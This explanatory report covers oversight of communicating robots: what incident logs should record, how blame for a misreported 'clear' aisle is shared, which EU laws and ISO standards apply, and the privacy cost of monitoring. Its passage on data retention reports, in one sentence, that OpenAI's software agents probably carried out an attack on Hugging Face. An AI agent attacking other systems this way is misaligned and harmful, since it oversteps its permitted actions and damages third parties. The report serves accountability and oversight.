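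Software might also monitor the supervisor. Nguyen and colleagues describe a system that used eye tracking and people's behaviour to judge whether their awareness was high or low, and it was right 74% of the time in a simulated task with two robots. That accuracy could be enough to prompt a break or a change of task, but not to decide whether somebody was paying attention just before an accident.

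### What a useful record contains

When something goes wrong, investigators need to reconstruct what the robots told each other and what the supervisor did about it. Suppose robot A reports that an aisle is clear, robot B asks for permission to enter, and the supervisor approves. A smear on A's lens has hidden a worker who is kneeling at the far end. Five seconds after entering, B hits her. A useful record would look like this:

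| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Sender | Robot A, with its software version |
| Time | Observed at 10:14:01, sent at 10:14:03 |
| Content | "Aisle 3 clear" |
| What the receiver did | Robot B asked to enter at 10:14:04 and entered at 10:14:10 |
| Who approved it | The supervisor on duty, at 10:14:09 |
| What he could see | A's camera image from 10:14:01, blurred at the far end, and six other requests waiting |

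Companies are most likely to leave out the last row. Without it, the record would show only that a person approved the movement, so he would appear to have caused the accident. The image shows that his check added very little, because he was looking through the same dirty lens that had caused the robot's error. Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording each approval together with the information the approver had. They also want every change in who controls a robot to be traceable to whoever approved it.

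The time between request and approval is also worth checking. If a supervisor approves hundreds of requests in about a second each, he is probably not reading them carefully. The company should then find out whether he has too many requests to review or whether they are so routine that the robots don't need to ask.

The times in the record are only useful if the robots' clocks agree, since a two-second error could make B seem to have moved before it had permission. The company should also keep a copy of the record that the robots can't change, in case an attacker who takes over a robot tries to erase its messages.

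### Who answers for the misreported aisle

The record shows how the false report led to the injury, but not who is responsible. Several people and companies could have prevented the injury, and how much responsibility each bears depends on facts that investigators would have to look for.

A's maker could have built it to detect a dirty lens and report "can't tell" instead of "clear". B's maker has to explain why B's own sensors didn't stop it. If B was designed to rely less on its sensors after another robot reported a clear aisle, one false message was enough to remove the worker's protection.

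The integrator, the company that connected the robots on this site, may have bought A from one maker and B from another without checking that "clear" meant the same thing on both. If A sent "clear" after checking only for pallets, and B treated the message as confirmation that no people were there, both robots would have worked as specified, and the makers might not have known about the mismatch.

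The warehouse company decides how often somebody cleans the lenses and how many robots each supervisor has. If it gave the supervisor 20 robots that together needed 90 minutes of attention an hour, it should have expected him to miss something. He had five seconds and a blurred image, and would deserve much more blame if the image had clearly shown the worker and no other requests had been waiting.

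In this version of the accident, the supervisor had the least power to prevent it, but he is the easiest to blame because his name is on the approval. In 2019, Madeleine Elish called this pattern a "moral crumple zone" because the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A company could create such a zone deliberately by requiring approvals that nobody has time to consider.

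The opposite danger is that nobody is held responsible. Perlo and colleagues argue that highly autonomous robots require clearer liability rules, and give the example of a robotic surgeon that removes a healthy organ by mistake. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which is due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, deals with part of the problem. It explicitly treats software as a product and lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. It doesn't cover the warehouse company's decision to give one supervisor too many robots, which falls under national employment and workplace safety laws.

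### What the rules cover

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people are told they are dealing with AI. Mondaq's *Yes, August 2 Still Matters* (2026) notes an exception for cases where this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Companies that use systems to recognise emotions must also inform the people exposed to them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

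People can usually tell that a humanoid is a machine, but not whether software or a person in another building is choosing its words. Article 50 requires companies to tell them when it is software, but not when it is a person. Someone who assumes she is talking to a program may therefore say or do things in front of the robot that she wouldn't in front of a stranger. EU data protection law may require the company to tell her about the cameras and who receives the images, but an announcement by the robot would be more useful.

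Article 50 mostly does not cover messages that robots send each other by radio. Seyfarth's *European Commission Press Release* (2026) summarises European Commission guidelines that exclude certain machine-to-machine outputs never presented to a person. The position is less clear for robots that speak to each other aloud, since people nearby hear messages meant for a machine. Providers must also mark synthetic speech in a form that other software can detect, although those whose systems were on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026.

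Which authority enforces these rules can depend on who made the model inside the robot. *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office oversees systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, while national authorities oversee most others. Two talking robots in the same shop could therefore come under different authorities.

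The AI Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems include human oversight and automatic logs. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into many regulated products. Machinery, which includes most robots, is treated differently. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the same amendments also changed the EU's Machinery Regulation. Perlo and colleagues had complained in 2025 that the overlap between the two laws created confusing requirements.

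The Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, comes closest to covering the accident in the aisle. Under the text adopted in 2023, neither connecting a machine to another device nor a failed wireless connection may create a hazardous situation. Autonomous mobile machines must have a function that sends a supervisor information and danger alerts remotely and lets the supervisor stop the machine. Some machines that learn must also communicate their planned actions to the people who work with them. Manufacturers must make it possible to log interventions, versions of safety software and, in some cases, safety-related decisions. But the regulation does not limit how many machines one person may supervise.

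ISO 10218:2025 is a technical standard with one part for industrial robots and another for the installations that use them. The new edition includes cybersecurity where it affects safety. The standard isn't a law, but companies can follow it to help show that they meet legal requirements. It doesn't cover humanoid robots in homes. In 2025, ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively.

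| Rule | Status | Does it reach messages between robots? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | In force since August 2026 | Mostly not, unless people hear or see them |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | From December 2027 or August 2028, with different treatment for machinery | Possibly, through logs and human oversight |
| Machinery Regulation | Due to apply from January 2027 | Yes, if they could create a hazard |
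| Cyber Resilience Act | Main duties due from December 2027 | Yes, it requires protection against tampering |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published, voluntary | Only where cybersecurity affects safety |
| ISO 25785-1 | Work began in 2025 | Not settled |

None of these rules clearly requires different makers to give "clear" the same meaning in their robots' messages, or companies to keep the messages that would show whether the meanings matched. Regulators could fix much of this problem by requiring integrators to document the meaning of every message that can start or permit a movement.

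### Watching robots also means watching people

The best objection to such records is that they contain information about people as well as robots. Supervisors need to see what the robots see, which may include a worker's mistakes, a patient undressing or a family argument.

*From Chat Control to Robot Control* (Akalin and Giaretta, 2026) develops the objection using an EU proposal against online child sexual abuse, which critics call "Chat Control". The European Commission's original 2022 version would have let authorities order communication services to scan private messages. In late 2025 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, made scanning formally voluntary but kept duties to assess and reduce risks. Negotiations with the European Parliament were ongoing in early 2026.

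The proposal doesn't mention robots, but Akalin and Giaretta think its definition of a communication service is broad enough that it could include robots that connect people. One example is AV1, a small robot that sits in a classroom and lets a child who can't attend take part from home. More than 1,600 were in use across Europe at the end of 2021. Akalin and Giaretta argue that because no company can eliminate the risk of abuse, a duty to keep reducing it could push companies to monitor more and more. Attackers could also exploit any access built for monitoring to see into the homes of the children the measure is meant to protect.

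As Akalin and Giaretta say, this is a warning about what could happen rather than a forecast. Their legal argument applies only to robots that connect people, such as one that carries a child's voice into a classroom, and not to a cart that sends its position to a forklift. Their concern about access applies more widely, because any system that lets a supervisor see through a robot's cameras could let an attacker do the same.

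One way to protect privacy is to process data on the robot, as Akalin and Giaretta recommend. A cart can detect a worker with its own computer and send "person in aisle 3" without sending her picture. This protects her privacy well if the robot sends only what others need to avoid her, but much less if it reports conclusions it has drawn about her. Akalin and Giaretta imagine a care robot that tells an old man's healthcare provider when he jokes about skipping his pills. Knowing that the robot analysed the joke on board would hardly make him feel less watched.

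Processing on board also makes supervision harder. If A sends only the words "aisle 3 clear", the supervisor can't see that its lens is dirty. A reasonable compromise would be for robots to send images only when they ask for help, and to blur people's faces but not their outlines.

Another reply is to delete data quickly, although this loses evidence of problems that nobody notices straight away. A company could keep the robots' messages for months, since they often contain little about people, but delete camera images within minutes unless an accident or a request for help made them relevant. OpenAI needed a week to find out that its own software agents, which were not robots, had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. A company that kept its logs for only three days would have deleted the records of the attack by then.

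Companies should base how long they keep each kind of data on how long the problems it could reveal usually take to appear. They should also limit what the data is used for. If a warehouse company uses accident records to check how fast people work, workers will have good reason to avoid the robots' cameras, which will make it harder for the robots to detect them.
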